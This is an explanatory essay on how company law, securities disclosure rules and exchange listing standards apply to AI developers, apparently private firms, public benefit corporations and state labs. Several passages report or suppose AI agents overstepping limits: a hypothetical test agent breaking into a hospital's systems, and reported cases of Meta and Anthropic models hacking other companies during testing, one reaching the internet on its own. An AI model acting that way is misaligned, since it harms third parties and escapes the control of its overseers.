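# Corporate governance rules and the AI developers they miss: private companies, public benefit corporations and state bodies

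## Three kinds of rule and four kinds of developer

Corporate governance is the set of rules and practices that determine who runs a company and whose interests those people must serve. Cihon, Schuett and Baum used the term broadly in *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2021), for how people manage, operate, regulate and finance corporations. Many of the strictest rules apply to companies whose shares trade on a stock exchange, and lawmakers wrote them to protect the people who buy those shares. A pension fund with a small stake in a carmaker cannot inspect the carmaker's books, so the law requires the carmaker to publish audited accounts.

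These rules apply unevenly to developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Frontier developers, the organisations that train the most capable general-purpose models, include some of the world's largest listed companies. They also include private companies, whose shares do not trade on any exchange, and public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public good alongside profit. Governments also train models, both in their own laboratories and through companies they control. This variety raises the questions of which rules apply to which developers, and whether the rules that do not apply to a developer would have protected anyone other than its investors.

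These rules matter because AI developers make the most important safety decisions internally. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026) that companies themselves decide how to train a model, how long to test it and when to release it, so corporate law already works as a kind of AI law. He opens with *Musk v. Altman*, in which two founders of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, litigated their disagreement over how to build AI as a dispute about charitable purpose, directors' duties and corporate control.

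### Company law, securities law and listing standards

Company law determines who runs a company and for whom. In the United States, the statute and court decisions of the state where a company is incorporated govern its board, wherever its offices are. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has its head office in San Francisco but is a Delaware corporation, so its directors answer to Delaware law. The trigger, meaning the fact that makes a rule apply, is incorporation, so company law applies regardless of how many shareholders a company has.

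Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with care and loyalty for the company and those it serves. In an ordinary company, those are ultimately the shareholders, who enforce the duties by voting directors out or suing them, often on the company's behalf. An outsider whom the company injures can usually sue for the injury, but lacks standing (the legal right to bring a particular claim) to sue the directors for running the company badly.

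Gadinis, interviewed in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), gave Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter as an example of how far loyalty to shareholders can go. Musk offered far more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth, so in Gadinis's view the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police a public forum.

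Company law does address harm to outsiders, but only indirectly. Delaware courts require a board to keep some system for monitoring the risks that are critical to the company's business, and a board that does not try to do so breaches its duty of loyalty. Gadinis expects product safety to become such a risk for AI companies as injured users win in court. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design that had harmed a teenager, and a board cannot easily dismiss such a verdict as ordinary business risk. Even so, the board's duty covers the teenager's injury only as a cost to the company.

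Securities law governs what companies must disclose to investors, both before they buy securities and while they hold them. Its main sources are two federal statutes, the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, and the rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) makes under them. A company that offers shares to the general public must normally register the offering with the SEC. A company must also file regular public reports if it is listed on a US exchange or has a large enough number of shareholders, even without a listing. A company with this duty is called a reporting company. The SEC enforces these rules through civil proceedings, federal prosecutors handle crimes, and investors who lose money can sue.

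The SEC does not judge whether a business is safe or a good investment. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public, carries the standard warning on its cover that no regulator has approved the shares or vouched for the prospectus.

The ban on fraud applies more widely than other parts of securities law. It covers practically any sale of shares, including an unlisted start-up's sale to a handful of funds. Nate, a private company, raised $42 million for a shopping app that it advertised as automated by AI, while contract workers in the Philippines and Romania filled the orders by hand. The SEC and federal prosecutors in New York brought cases in April 2025, as Gadinis recounts. However, the authorities punished the lie to investors, and a private company that tells its investors the truth about a dangerous product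 commits no fraud on them.

Exchange listing standards are the narrowest of these bodies of rules. Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange each write a rulebook, which the SEC must approve and which a company accepts when it lists. The rules concern the board. Most directors must normally be independent, meaning free of significant ties to the company, and an audit committee of independent directors must oversee the accounts. The rules are again meant to benefit shareholders, especially small ones who cannot watch the managers themselves. The exchange enforces the rules, and its heaviest penalty is to remove the company's shares from trading.

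Listed companies do not always have to follow all the governance rules. Nasdaq lets a "controlled company", in which one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors, do without a majority of independent directors. Anthropic has this status because its founders own a company that holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

Anthropic became subject to the three kinds of rule in stages, as it met the trigger for each. Company law had governed it since its founding in 2021. It took on the reporting duties and the exchange's rulebook in autumn 2026, when it filed its registration statement on 26 October and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The listing did not change the risk its models posed to outsiders.

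### Ownership, listing and purpose

Everyday labels for developers mix up several facts. "Public" is the worst of them, because anyone can buy shares in a public company, while the government runs a public laboratory. Safer questions are who owns the developer, whether its shares trade on an exchange, and what purpose its charter (a corporation's founding document) sets for its directors.

Public benefit corporations (PBCs) differ in the last of these. Delaware law requires a PBC's directors to balance the financial interests of shareholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. If Twitter had been a PBC, its board might have had to consider more than the price on offer. A PBC still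 has shareholders who hope for a return, and its legal form doesn't prevent it from listing its shares.

Several public benefit corporations (PBCs) are listed on stock exchanges. Ortutay names the glasses seller Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems, all far smaller than Anthropic. Veeva listed in 2013 as an ordinary company, then changed its purpose by becoming a PBC in 2021 and stayed listed. xAI, Musk's AI company, changed its purpose twice without being listed. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies on safety, xAI started in Nevada in March 2023 as a standard for-profit company, became a benefit corporation (Nevada's version of the form) a month later, and dropped that status in May 2024. It continued to describe itself in court as a benefit corporation until at least May 2025.

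State-controlled AI developers can be publicly listed or have no shares at all. China Telecom, which the Chinese state controls, trains its own family of language models, TeleChat. Its shares trade in Hong Kong and Shanghai. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which trains the Falcon models, has no shares because it is part of the emirate's government research system.

The main developers stood as follows in December 2026.

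| Developer | Who owns it | Do its shares trade? | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Public investors, with extra votes for the founders | Yes | Ordinary for-profit |
| Microsoft | Public investors | Yes | Ordinary for-profit |
| Meta | Public investors, with extra votes for the founder | Yes | Ordinary for-profit |
| Anthropic | Founders, staff, business partners and public investors | Yes, since November 2026 | PBC |
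| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation (in control), Microsoft, staff and other investors | No | PBC |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX | Only through SpaceX, since June 2026 | Ordinary for-profit |
| DeepSeek (China) | Its founder and other private holders | No | Ordinary for-profit |
| Alibaba (China) | Public investors | Yes | Ordinary for-profit |
| China Telecom | Chinese state (majority) and public investors | Yes | Ordinary for-profit |
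| Technology Innovation Institute (Abu Dhabi) | Government of Abu Dhabi | No shares | Public research |

OpenAI, the developer that people most often misclassify, is still a private company and a PBC. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has controlled it since its restructuring in October 2025, with roughly a quarter of the shares. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI sent the SEC preliminary paperwork for a share offering in June 2026. A confidential draft lets the SEC's staff comment in private, but it does not list the company or start regular public reporting. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out an offering in 2026, according to Ma's *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026).

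xAI is harder to place. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, merged with it shortly before raising $75 billion from the public in June, as Ruwitch (2026), in *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*, reported. Nobody can buy shares in xAI alone. Investors buy a rocket and satellite business with an AI developer inside it, and SpaceX reports to them on the whole.

The same is true of Google DeepMind within Alphabet and of Alibaba's cloud division, and this limits what a listing reveals about AI. Disclosure under securities law generally depends on what would matter to an investor in the entire group, so a serious event in one laboratory can be minor for a company that earns most of its money elsewhere. Gadinis found that Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta did not disclose revenue even for their leading AI products, Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI. Anthropic's reports may prove more informative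 because AI is its only business.

Developers' positions in the table also change quickly. In January 2026 neither SpaceX nor Anthropic had listed. Anthropic's offering has since raised $81.3 billion, breaking the record set by SpaceX's, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Any policy that depends on which developers are private has to allow for companies changing that status within months, at a time they choose.

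### The argument from missing rules

The worry that corporate governance leaves some AI developers out can be put as an argument with three premises.

1. Each body of rules applies only to organisations that meet its trigger.
2. Some AI developers do not meet the trigger, or their directors owe duties of a different kind.
3. The missing rules would have reduced the risk to the public.

Corporate governance rules miss some AI developers, and other instruments should fill that gap. Candidates include laws that apply above a certain level of computing power or revenue, independent audits, conditions in government contracts, and international agreements.

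The first premise is true but narrow. Listing standards and regular SEC reporting requirements do not apply to private companies with few shareholders. Company law applies to every company, and the ban on securities fraud applies to nearly all that raise money. Only a body that is not a company, such as a government agency or a state laboratory, can fall outside all of these rules, and other public law then governs it.

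The table supports the second premise, but for fewer developers than one might expect. OpenAI, DeepSeek and the Abu Dhabi institute are not listed. Directors of Anthropic and OpenAI have a wider legal duty than those of Alphabet or Meta, but they are not exempt from the law. If OpenAI does list, the largest American developers will all be listed companies or parts of one, and the rules for listed companies will cover more of the industry without any new law. Those rules would still not cover DeepSeek and the state laboratories.

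The third premise is much less secure. In its favour, shareholders do have ways to influence a company. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2021), summarising the paper by Cihon, Schuett and Baum, says investors can press managers privately, vote on resolutions, replace the board, sell their shares or go to court. Gadinis also told Ortutay that he expects a listed Anthropic to disclose much more information, partly because the law requires it and partly because many more people will ask for it.

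But investors can use those levers for or against safety. ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) described new pressure from shareholders to make money from a technology that Anthropic's leaders regard as a possible threat to human existence. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the pull between safety and progress one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company". Altman gave AI safety as a reason for not listing OpenAI yet. His explanation is weak evidence because he is an interested party, but it gives some reason to doubt that listing clearly makes a developer safer.

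Gadinis raises a deeper objection, that a company's legal form gives its leaders discretion without telling them how to use it. The duty of oversight requires directors to pay attention but leaves the conclusions to them, and disclosure law requires candour about decisions without regulating the decisions themselves. If he is right, a private developer avoids some duties to be candid with investors, but it does not avoid a rule about how safe a model must be, because these laws contain no such rule. Cihon, Schuett and Baum were more hopeful about what investors, workers, managers and others could achieve within this loose framework, but they identified opportunities and did not try to measure how well any of them works.

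If the third premise fails, the problem would get larger. Alphabet and Meta comply with all three bodies of rules, and if those rules do little for the public, then people outside the company are exposed to listed developers as well as private ones. The case for new instruments would then rest on the danger of the models and would cover every developer. If the premise holds, extending some of the existing duties to unlisted developers would be a simpler remedy. A concrete incident is a better test of the premise than the general purposes of investor protection.

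Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself, and the agent breaks into a hospital's computer system. The developer's staff discover the break-in from their own records before the hospital notices. Does any rule require them to tell their board, the hospital or a public authority? If they keep quiet, who has the power to act?

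## What listed companies must do, and what it does for AI safety

Suppose the developer whose agent broke into the hospital is listed on a US exchange. It then has duties that an unlisted company can avoid. It must file regular reports, have its chief executive certify them, have independent directors oversee its accounts, and hold a shareholder vote every year. The argument from missing rules holds only if these duties protect people other than shareholders. If they do, at least one of them should bring the break-in to the attention of someone who can act on it, or make the company more careful beforehand.

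### Materiality

Most disclosure duties cover only material information. The US Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would find it important in deciding how to vote. Courts apply the same test to decisions to buy or sell shares. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), whether an event that may never happen is material depends on its probability and size, in light of the company's activity as a whole. The SEC (2023) kept this standard in its rule on cybersecurity incidents and repeated the Supreme Court's view that doubts about materiality should be resolved in favour of investors.

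Suppose the developer sees a 10% chance that the hospital sues and wins $50 million, an expected cost of $5 million. That is 5% of revenue for a start-up with yearly revenue of $100 million, and its investors would want to know. For Alphabet, with revenue of about $400 billion, it is roughly a thousandth of 1%. The patients whose records the agent opened are equally exposed in both cases. Companies must also consider their reputation and how regulators are likely to react, which can make a small sum important, but size still matters a great deal. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, has written about such "materiality blindspots" at large firms.

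Harm to outsiders therefore counts only to the extent that it costs the company money. Secrecy makes this worse, because the hospital cannot sue if it never finds out who broke in. As a result, a well-hidden break-in can look less material than one reported in the news. Investors might well want to know about the concealment, since exposure would be expensive, but managers who expect to keep the secret will give that expense less weight.

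According to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, Meta's share of the damages in the Los Angeles verdict on addictive design was $4.2 million, against yearly revenue of about $200 billion. On those figures, the injury to one teenager is immaterial to Meta's shareholders. The verdict may still be material as the first of many, because other plaintiffs can bring the same claim.

### Reports, signatures and controls

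A listed company must file an annual report, quarterly reports, and a current report within days of certain events, such as a bankruptcy or the departure of a director. The annual report contains audited accounts, a description of the business, major lawsuits and a list of risk factors, which are the main reasons an investment might lose money. An AI developer's annual report would show its revenue, its spending on computing and the larger legal threats it faces. The forms have no item for safety test results or for a list of incidents involving models, and releasing a dangerous model is not one of the events that require a current report.

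Listed companies disclose AI dangers mostly as risk factors. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability, examined 26 companies in ten sectors and found AI risks disclosed in every sector. The rise is weak evidence about safety, because companies have a legal reason to list everything. A 1995 statute shields many forecasts from lawsuits if the company accompanies them with suitable warnings. Gadinis writes that "our laws reward broader enumeration with broader protection."

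Investors can sue a listed company for misleading them if it presents a risk as hypothetical after it has come true. In 2018 Alphabet discovered a software flaw that had exposed the data of users of its Google+ social network, but it told investors in its next quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let investors sue on this ground in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. A listed developer that knows about the hospital would therefore be unwise to write that its agents "could" one day enter someone else's systems. But it could correct that sentence in its next report, perhaps months later, without naming the hospital.

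The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each annual and quarterly report. They must state that the report contains no material misstatement, that the accounts are fair, and that they have evaluated the company's disclosure controls, the procedures for getting information from staff to the people who decide what to publish. Knowingly making a false certification is a crime.

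Of these duties, disclosure controls come closest to helping in the hospital case. In 2021 the SEC fined First American Financial, a title insurer, almost $490,000 because its executives made public statements about a flaw that exposed customers' documents without knowing that security staff had known about it for months. By the same reasoning, a listed AI developer needs a process for reporting its testing laboratory's findings to the executives who sign its reports. The staff who found the break-in would then have to tell somebody senior, and the executives would be legally required to decide whether investors needed to hear about it.

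Internal control over financial reporting is narrower. Managers must assess each year whether their systems produce reliable accounts, and at larger companies an outside auditor must also attest to those systems. In 2024 a federal judge in New York rejected the SEC's argument that the cyber defences of SolarWinds, a software company, were "internal accounting controls". The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025. An auditor has even less reason to check whether a test environment can contain an AI agent than to check a company's cyber defences.

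The audit committee's independent directors hire and oversee the auditor and must set up a channel for complaints about accounting. A board may also assign AI risk to this committee or to another one. Microsoft's internal council on responsible AI reports through the chief executive to the board's committee on environmental, social and public policy matters, an arrangement that no listing standard required.

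Sarbanes-Oxley also bars reporting companies from retaliating against employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing. The employee must reasonably believe that the conduct is mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or that it breaks an SEC rule or a federal law against defrauding shareholders. This probably protects an engineer who reports that the company hid a material break-in from investors, but probably not one who reports only that the agent is dangerous. California's frontier AI law, by contrast, protects employees who tell the authorities about certain dangers (Fontenot, Broder and colleagues, *Corporate Governance 2026*, 2026), even if nobody deceived an investor.

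### Lighter duties for new arrivals

The SEC is trying to lighten several of these duties. According to A&O Shearman's *SEC proposes amendments to permit optional semiannual reporting*, it proposed on 5 May 2026 to let companies replace their three quarterly reports with one half-year report, as part of what its chairman, Paul Atkins, calls an agenda to "Make IPOs Great Again". Four Wharton scholars argued in *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) that the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harms.

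A second proposal that month matters more for AI developers. The SEC now sorts companies into overlapping classes, largely by size, and the biggest face the fullest duties soon after they list. The proposal would give every newly listed company, regardless of size, at least five years of lighter duties (Cooley, *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Rules and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations*, 2026). Very large companies would get this relief for the first time (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Cleary Discusses SEC's Proposed Filer Status Framework and Expanded Disclosure Relief*, 2026).

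Georgiev told the SEC that about 81% of the domestic companies in its analysis could omit risk factors from their periodic reports and skip an auditor's attestation of their controls. GE Vernova, an energy company whose publicly held shares were worth $144 billion, would be among them because it separated from its parent so recently. The relief would also end shareholders' advisory votes on executive pay, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

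Anthropic and SpaceX both listed in 2026, so under this proposal they could use the lighter regime until 2031. Both might still publish risk factors, because the warnings give them legal protection. But whether a listing subjects a developer to the full set of duties will depend on what the SEC finally adopts. The exchanges may relax their own standards too. According to a November 2026 headline on CLS Blue Sky Blog, the New York Stock Exchange might give newly listed firms five years to build an audit function.

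### The break-in under the SEC's cyber rule

The SEC's 2023 rule seems at first to cover the hospital. Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for current reports, requires a company to disclose any material cybersecurity incident it experiences and to describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact on the company. The company must do this within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, and it may not unreasonably delay that decision. The US Attorney General can postpone publication for reasons of national security or public safety.

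The SEC defines an incident as an unauthorised occurrence on a company's information systems, or conducted through them, that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information they hold. The agent's break-in was unauthorised, since nobody approved it and the SEC treats accidents as unauthorised occurrences, and it was conducted through the developer's own computers. But it generally wouldn't count as an incident, because the systems and records it endangered belong to the hospital.

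If the agent first defeated the developer's own access controls to reach the internet, it compromised the integrity of the developer's systems before it touched the hospital's, and that earlier step could count as an incident at the developer. The developer would have to report it only if it found the incident material, and the report would describe the effect on the developer. Item 1.05 does not require the developer to notify the hospital. If the hospital belongs to a listed chain, the chain would have its own duty to report a material incident, but only after learning of it.

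The SEC could amend the definition to include incidents that a company causes in other people's systems. That would close the gap in the definition but leave materiality in place, so the largest developers could still keep quiet about most break-ins. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, look to the cyber rule for lessons on reporting AI incidents, but the current pressure is to weaken that rule. According to freewritings.law, SIFMA and four banking associations used their *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (April 2026) to ask the SEC to repeal or narrow both Item 1.05 and the companion rule on cyber risk management, complaining that no other risk has a standalone disclosure rule of this kind. The SEC has apparently not proposed either change.

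Meta, a listed developer, has already had a real incident of this type. On 5 August 2026 a spokesperson confirmed that one of its models had hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing (ABC7 San Francisco, *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing*, 2026). The model had reached the internet on its own (ABC News, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, 2026). It was the third such case in a few weeks (CBS News, *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*). Anthropic, which did not list until November, had already reported that its models hacked three companies. A few announcements in one summer cannot show why companies disclose incidents, but Anthropic did so without any duty to report to the SEC. Publicity about other developers' incidents may have mattered more than being listed.

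### What the largest developers tell investors

Gadinis compared what Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta write in their mandatory annual reports with what they publish voluntarily. The mandatory reports contained many grand claims about AI and almost no data. Alphabet said it had been an AI-first company since 2016, and Meta promised "personal superintelligence". The useful material was in the voluntary documents, at least for Microsoft and Alphabet. Since May 2024 Microsoft has published a yearly report on responsible AI, which describes its internal offices, reviews of sensitive uses and framework for tracking dangerous capabilities. Alphabet has published yearly updates on its AI principles since 2019.

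Meta published little in either place. The AI risk factor in the annual report it filed in January 2025 has a one-sentence heading, which warns that its AI initiatives might fail and hurt its business, reputation or results, followed by several paragraphs on regulation, cost and harmful output. Gadinis presents the heading as the whole risk factor, which is somewhat unfair, but the paragraphs treat harm to others chiefly as a risk to Meta, which supports his broader point. Law360's *Smaller Tech Companies Top List Of Model AI Disclosures* reports that a separate analysis of 18 Silicon Valley companies also found Meta and Alphabet lagging behind three smaller companies that set the standard.

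Microsoft's chief executive and finance chief certify the annual report under Sarbanes-Oxley, while its chief responsible AI officer signs the transparency report, which that certification requirement doesn't cover. The strictest legal assurance therefore applies to the filings that contain the least about safety. Fraud law still applies to voluntary statements that mislead investors, but a company can avoid that risk by not publishing any.

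State AI laws may narrow this escape. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) warn companies in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that people can now compare state-required transparency reports and incident disclosures with what a company told its investors. If a developer reported a serious incident to a state while assuring shareholders that its controls worked, the mismatch would help a plaintiff. Securities law would then reinforce a safety rule that another law created.

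Lawsuits over AI claims have also tested whether a company told investors the truth. Cerence, which makes voice assistants for cars, settled for $30 million in December 2024 over allegations that it had overstated how widely carmakers had adopted its AI. It was the largest reported settlement of its type when Gadinis wrote.

The case about Cruise, the self-driving unit of General Motors, depended on how precise the company's statements were. In March 2025 a federal judge allowed investors to pursue the statement that Cruise had taken the "human out of the loop", because they could test it against the fact that remote operators had stepped in every four or five miles. The judge dismissed claims over the words "fully autonomous" and "fully driverless". Courts treated Tesla's descriptions of its driving software as "superhuman" and "absurdly safe" as puffery, or praise too vague for an investor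 to rely on, and an appeals court agreed in December 2025. Unfortunately, companies could learn from these rulings that a vague promise of safety carries less legal risk than a measurable one.

Cruise is also the nearest precedent for the hospital case. In October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a Cruise robotaxi then struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise at first did not properly tell regulators about the dragging. California's motor vehicle department suspended its driverless permits within weeks, and Cruise later admitted to filing a false report with the federal road safety agency. Investors sued over their losses. The authorities that took the cars off the road used powers over vehicles that applied regardless of who owned Cruise or whether its parent, General Motors, was listed.

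### Shareholder votes and founders' shares

Shareholders elect directors and can put proposals to a vote. Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, an investor who has held as little as $2,000 of shares for three years can normally make the company print a proposal in its voting papers. The votes are almost always advisory, but support can be high enough for a board to notice. Proposals asking for reports on AI won about 37% of the vote at Apple in February 2024, about 43% at Netflix that June, and about a fifth at Microsoft in December 2023. They dealt with matters such as ethical guidelines and misinformation, and none asked a company to hold back a dangerous model.

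Founders who hold shares with extra votes can defeat proposals that most other shareholders support. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, owns shares with ten votes each, which give him about 61% of the votes from roughly an eighth of the shares. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of its votes in the same way, and one class of Alphabet shares has no vote at all. If a founder with a fraction *f* of the votes opposes a proposal, and a fraction *s* of all other votes support it, the proposal receives *s*(1 − *f*) of the total. At Meta, a proposal that Zuckerberg opposed would receive about 39% even if all other votes supported it.

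The same formula can be used to estimate outside investors' support from published results. In May 2024 a proposal that Meta report on misinformation from generative AI received about a sixth of the votes. If Zuckerberg voted against it and every share voted, support among the other 39% of votes was about 0.167 ÷ 0.39, or 43%. That is roughly the level of support among outside investors at Netflix, but those at Meta had no prospect of winning. They also cannot replace the directors. They can sell their shares, which may lower the price but does not change who controls the company.

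The SEC has begun to dismantle the shareholder proposal system. Companies that wanted to exclude a proposal used to ask SEC staff to assess their reasons. For the 2025–2026 season, the staff accepted any company's own statement that it had a reasonable basis, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Suspicion of Shareholder Proposals Hurts Corporate Democracy*. Investors filed five lawsuits within a month, compared with fewer than 30 in the previous half-century, according to Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process*. Still, Mayer Brown's *Chair Atkins Addresses Materiality and Shareholder Proposal Reform* reported that only about six companies were sued during the season, a small share of those that excluded proposals.

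On 16 September 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8. It argued that the rule exceeds the authority Congress gave the agency and intrudes on state company law, and that many of the original reasons for it have not held up in practice. States and companies' own bylaws would decide what role shareholder proposals have. According to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*, no state currently makes boards publish them, so managers would have much more freedom to leave them out. If the rule is abolished, listed and private developers will differ less in this respect.

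Shareholders who have power may use it for purposes other than AI safety. According to Gadinis, Apple lost about $900 billion of market value after it delayed the AI features it had promised for Siri, and a shareholder suit followed. Investors can punish a company over AI, but in this case they did so because its features were delayed.

### The board's duty of oversight

Delaware boards' duty to monitor critical risks comes from state case law, not SEC rules, and applies whether or not a company is listed. In the *Caremark* case of 1996, the state's Court of Chancery held that directors must try in good faith to have a system that informs them whether the company is obeying the law. Directors can breach this duty by never trying to set up such a system or by knowingly ignoring its warnings. Delaware courts treat both as disloyalty, so a company's charter cannot excuse directors from paying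 damages for them, as it can for carelessness.

Shareholder claims that directors had failed in their duty of oversight rarely survived before *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the shareholder's complaint, its board had no food safety committee, no regular discussion of food safety and no procedure requiring managers to pass on bad test results. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. Filing ordinary compliance paperwork is not enough to meet the duty of oversight.

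Blue Bell was a private company, so the leading case on oversight shows that the duty applies to unlisted Delaware corporations. The duty covers the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic as well as those of Alphabet and Meta. It does not cover the boards of Microsoft, a Washington corporation, or SpaceX, a Texas one, which are governed by their own states' law.

Gadinis applies *Marchand* to OpenAI. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, a family alleges that features of GPT-4o fostered psychological dependency, and that managers, to launch before a competitor, overrode a safety team's request for more testing time. He sees this as the kind of warning that a Delaware board must not ignore. These are still allegations, and because the family is suing over an injury rather than the board's supervision, a verdict in its favor would bear on the board's duty only indirectly, as the Los Angeles verdict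 does.

This duty would help in the hospital case. A board with no means of learning that an agent had escaped a test would be in a poor legal position, and a board that learned of it and did nothing would be in a worse one, so sensible directors would set up a reporting line in advance. But enforcement is weak. A shareholder has to sue on the company's behalf and prove bad faith, and since 2025 Delaware law has limited the internal records that shareholders can demand to find evidence. Any damages go to the company, and the hospital has no standing to bring such a claim. The practical result, according to Fontenot and colleagues, is that directors and officers are not normally liable for their company's violations unless they took part in the wrongdoing or completely neglected their supervisory duties. A board that received the report, discussed it and decided to stay silent might well have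 met its duty of oversight, if its silence broke no other law.

### Whether company governance can handle catastrophic risk

In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School argues that these tools cannot handle the worst dangers. He draws on the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back under pressure from investors and staff. A company that is serious about a social purpose must restrain both its investors and its executives, he argues, but ordinary governance gives power to both. Unusual structures tend to give way to the pursuit of profit over time, which the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift". Making directors independent does not solve this, because independence lets them pursue safety but gives them no reason to. He thinks the best hope for private governance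 is to make safety profitable.

He goes further on catastrophic risk. As Board Agenda summarises his argument, governments have to take on the task because even a safety-minded board would be too late to shut down an AI system that had become uncontrollable. One boardroom crisis at an unlisted company is thin support for a claim about company governance in general, but the point about timing does not depend on that crisis. Votes, lawsuits and share sales mostly correct a company after something has gone wrong. Blue Bell's board could improve food safety after the outbreak, but there may be no such opportunity after an AI catastrophe, and the shareholders who might have sued would be among its victims.

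Gadinis's claim that corporate law already works as AI law conflicts with this less than it seems to, because it is mostly about where the rules for AI come from. In his account, companies develop rules internally, and legislators then turn them into public law. Microsoft's process for reviewing sensitive uses has handled more than 900 submissions, and he argues that the EU's AI Act largely reproduces the structure of such internal systems. He does not argue that the companies' rules are good enough.

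His example of failure shows how much such a draft can matter. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged an account whose owner was planning gun violence. A safety team urged the company to notify the authorities. Its leaders closed the account instead, because the case did not meet their internal threshold of a "credible and imminent" threat. The user later carried out the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. As in the hospital case, a developer held information that outsiders needed, and its own policy determined whether they received it. An annual report to shareholders would not have changed the threshold. Canada has since introduced legislation that could require developers to report such threats to the authorities.

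Leo Strine, who wrote the *Marchand* opinion as Delaware's chief justice, did more than most judges to strengthen the duty of oversight. Yet Strine (2025) insists on the "enduring importance of external regulation" of how companies use AI, and warns against letting corporations undermine it. *Marchand* itself depended on external regulation, because inspectors had found problems at Blue Bell's plants for years before the outbreak, and the court faulted the board for having no way to hear about them.

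## Privately held developers

OpenAI is worth more than nearly every company that reports to the SEC. In April 2026 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said its valuation would place it among the 15 largest companies in the S&P 500. By June it was valued at $852 billion, according to ABC News, but it had still not told the public how much money it was making. OpenAI files no annual or quarterly reports with the SEC, so the SEC's cyber rule would not apply to it if its agent broke into the hospital.

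### When a company must start reporting

A US company can become a reporting company in three ways. It can list its shares on an exchange. It can sell shares to the public in an offering registered with the SEC, even if the shares never trade on an exchange. Or its number of shareholders can exceed a legal limit.

The SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* (2024) gives the current thresholds for the last of these. A company must register if it has more than $10 million in total assets and a class of shares held by either 2,000 holders of record or 500 who are not accredited investors. Accredited investors are, broadly, institutions and people with a yearly income above $200,000 or a net worth above $1 million, excluding their home. The company checks its assets and holders on the last day of its financial year and, if it meets the thresholds, has 120 days to register, according to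 the SEC.

This test does not depend on a company's valuation, and any frontier developer exceeds the asset threshold, since $10 million buys only a few hundred advanced AI chips. Whether a developer meets the test therefore depends on its number of holders, which two rules keep low.

The first concerns who counts as a holder. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definition of securities "held of record"* counts the person whom the company's own records identify as the owner. SEC staff guidance, reproduced by the accounting firm PwC, adds that a company need not count the people who ultimately benefit from the shares. A fund that buys shares with the money of 90 clients is therefore one holder. Custodians are different because they only look after shares for others, and each trust or account behind a custodian can count separately, according to PwC's *How is the number of record holders determined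 under Rule 12g5-1?*

The second rule lets a company leave out people who received their shares under an employee compensation plan, if the company did not have to register those shares.

A hypothetical developer has one class of shares, and investors value it at $500 billion. Its only unaccredited shareholders are some of its staff.

| Holders on the company's list | Number on the list | Number that count | People or firms with money at stake |
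| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founders and business partners | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Venture capital funds, with 20 investors each | 150 | 150 | 3,000 |
| Special purpose vehicles, with 90 investors each | 60 | 60 | 5,400 |
| Mutual funds, with 200,000 investors each | 10 | 10 | 2,000,000 |
| Wealthy people who bought shares from staff | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Current and former staff | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 |
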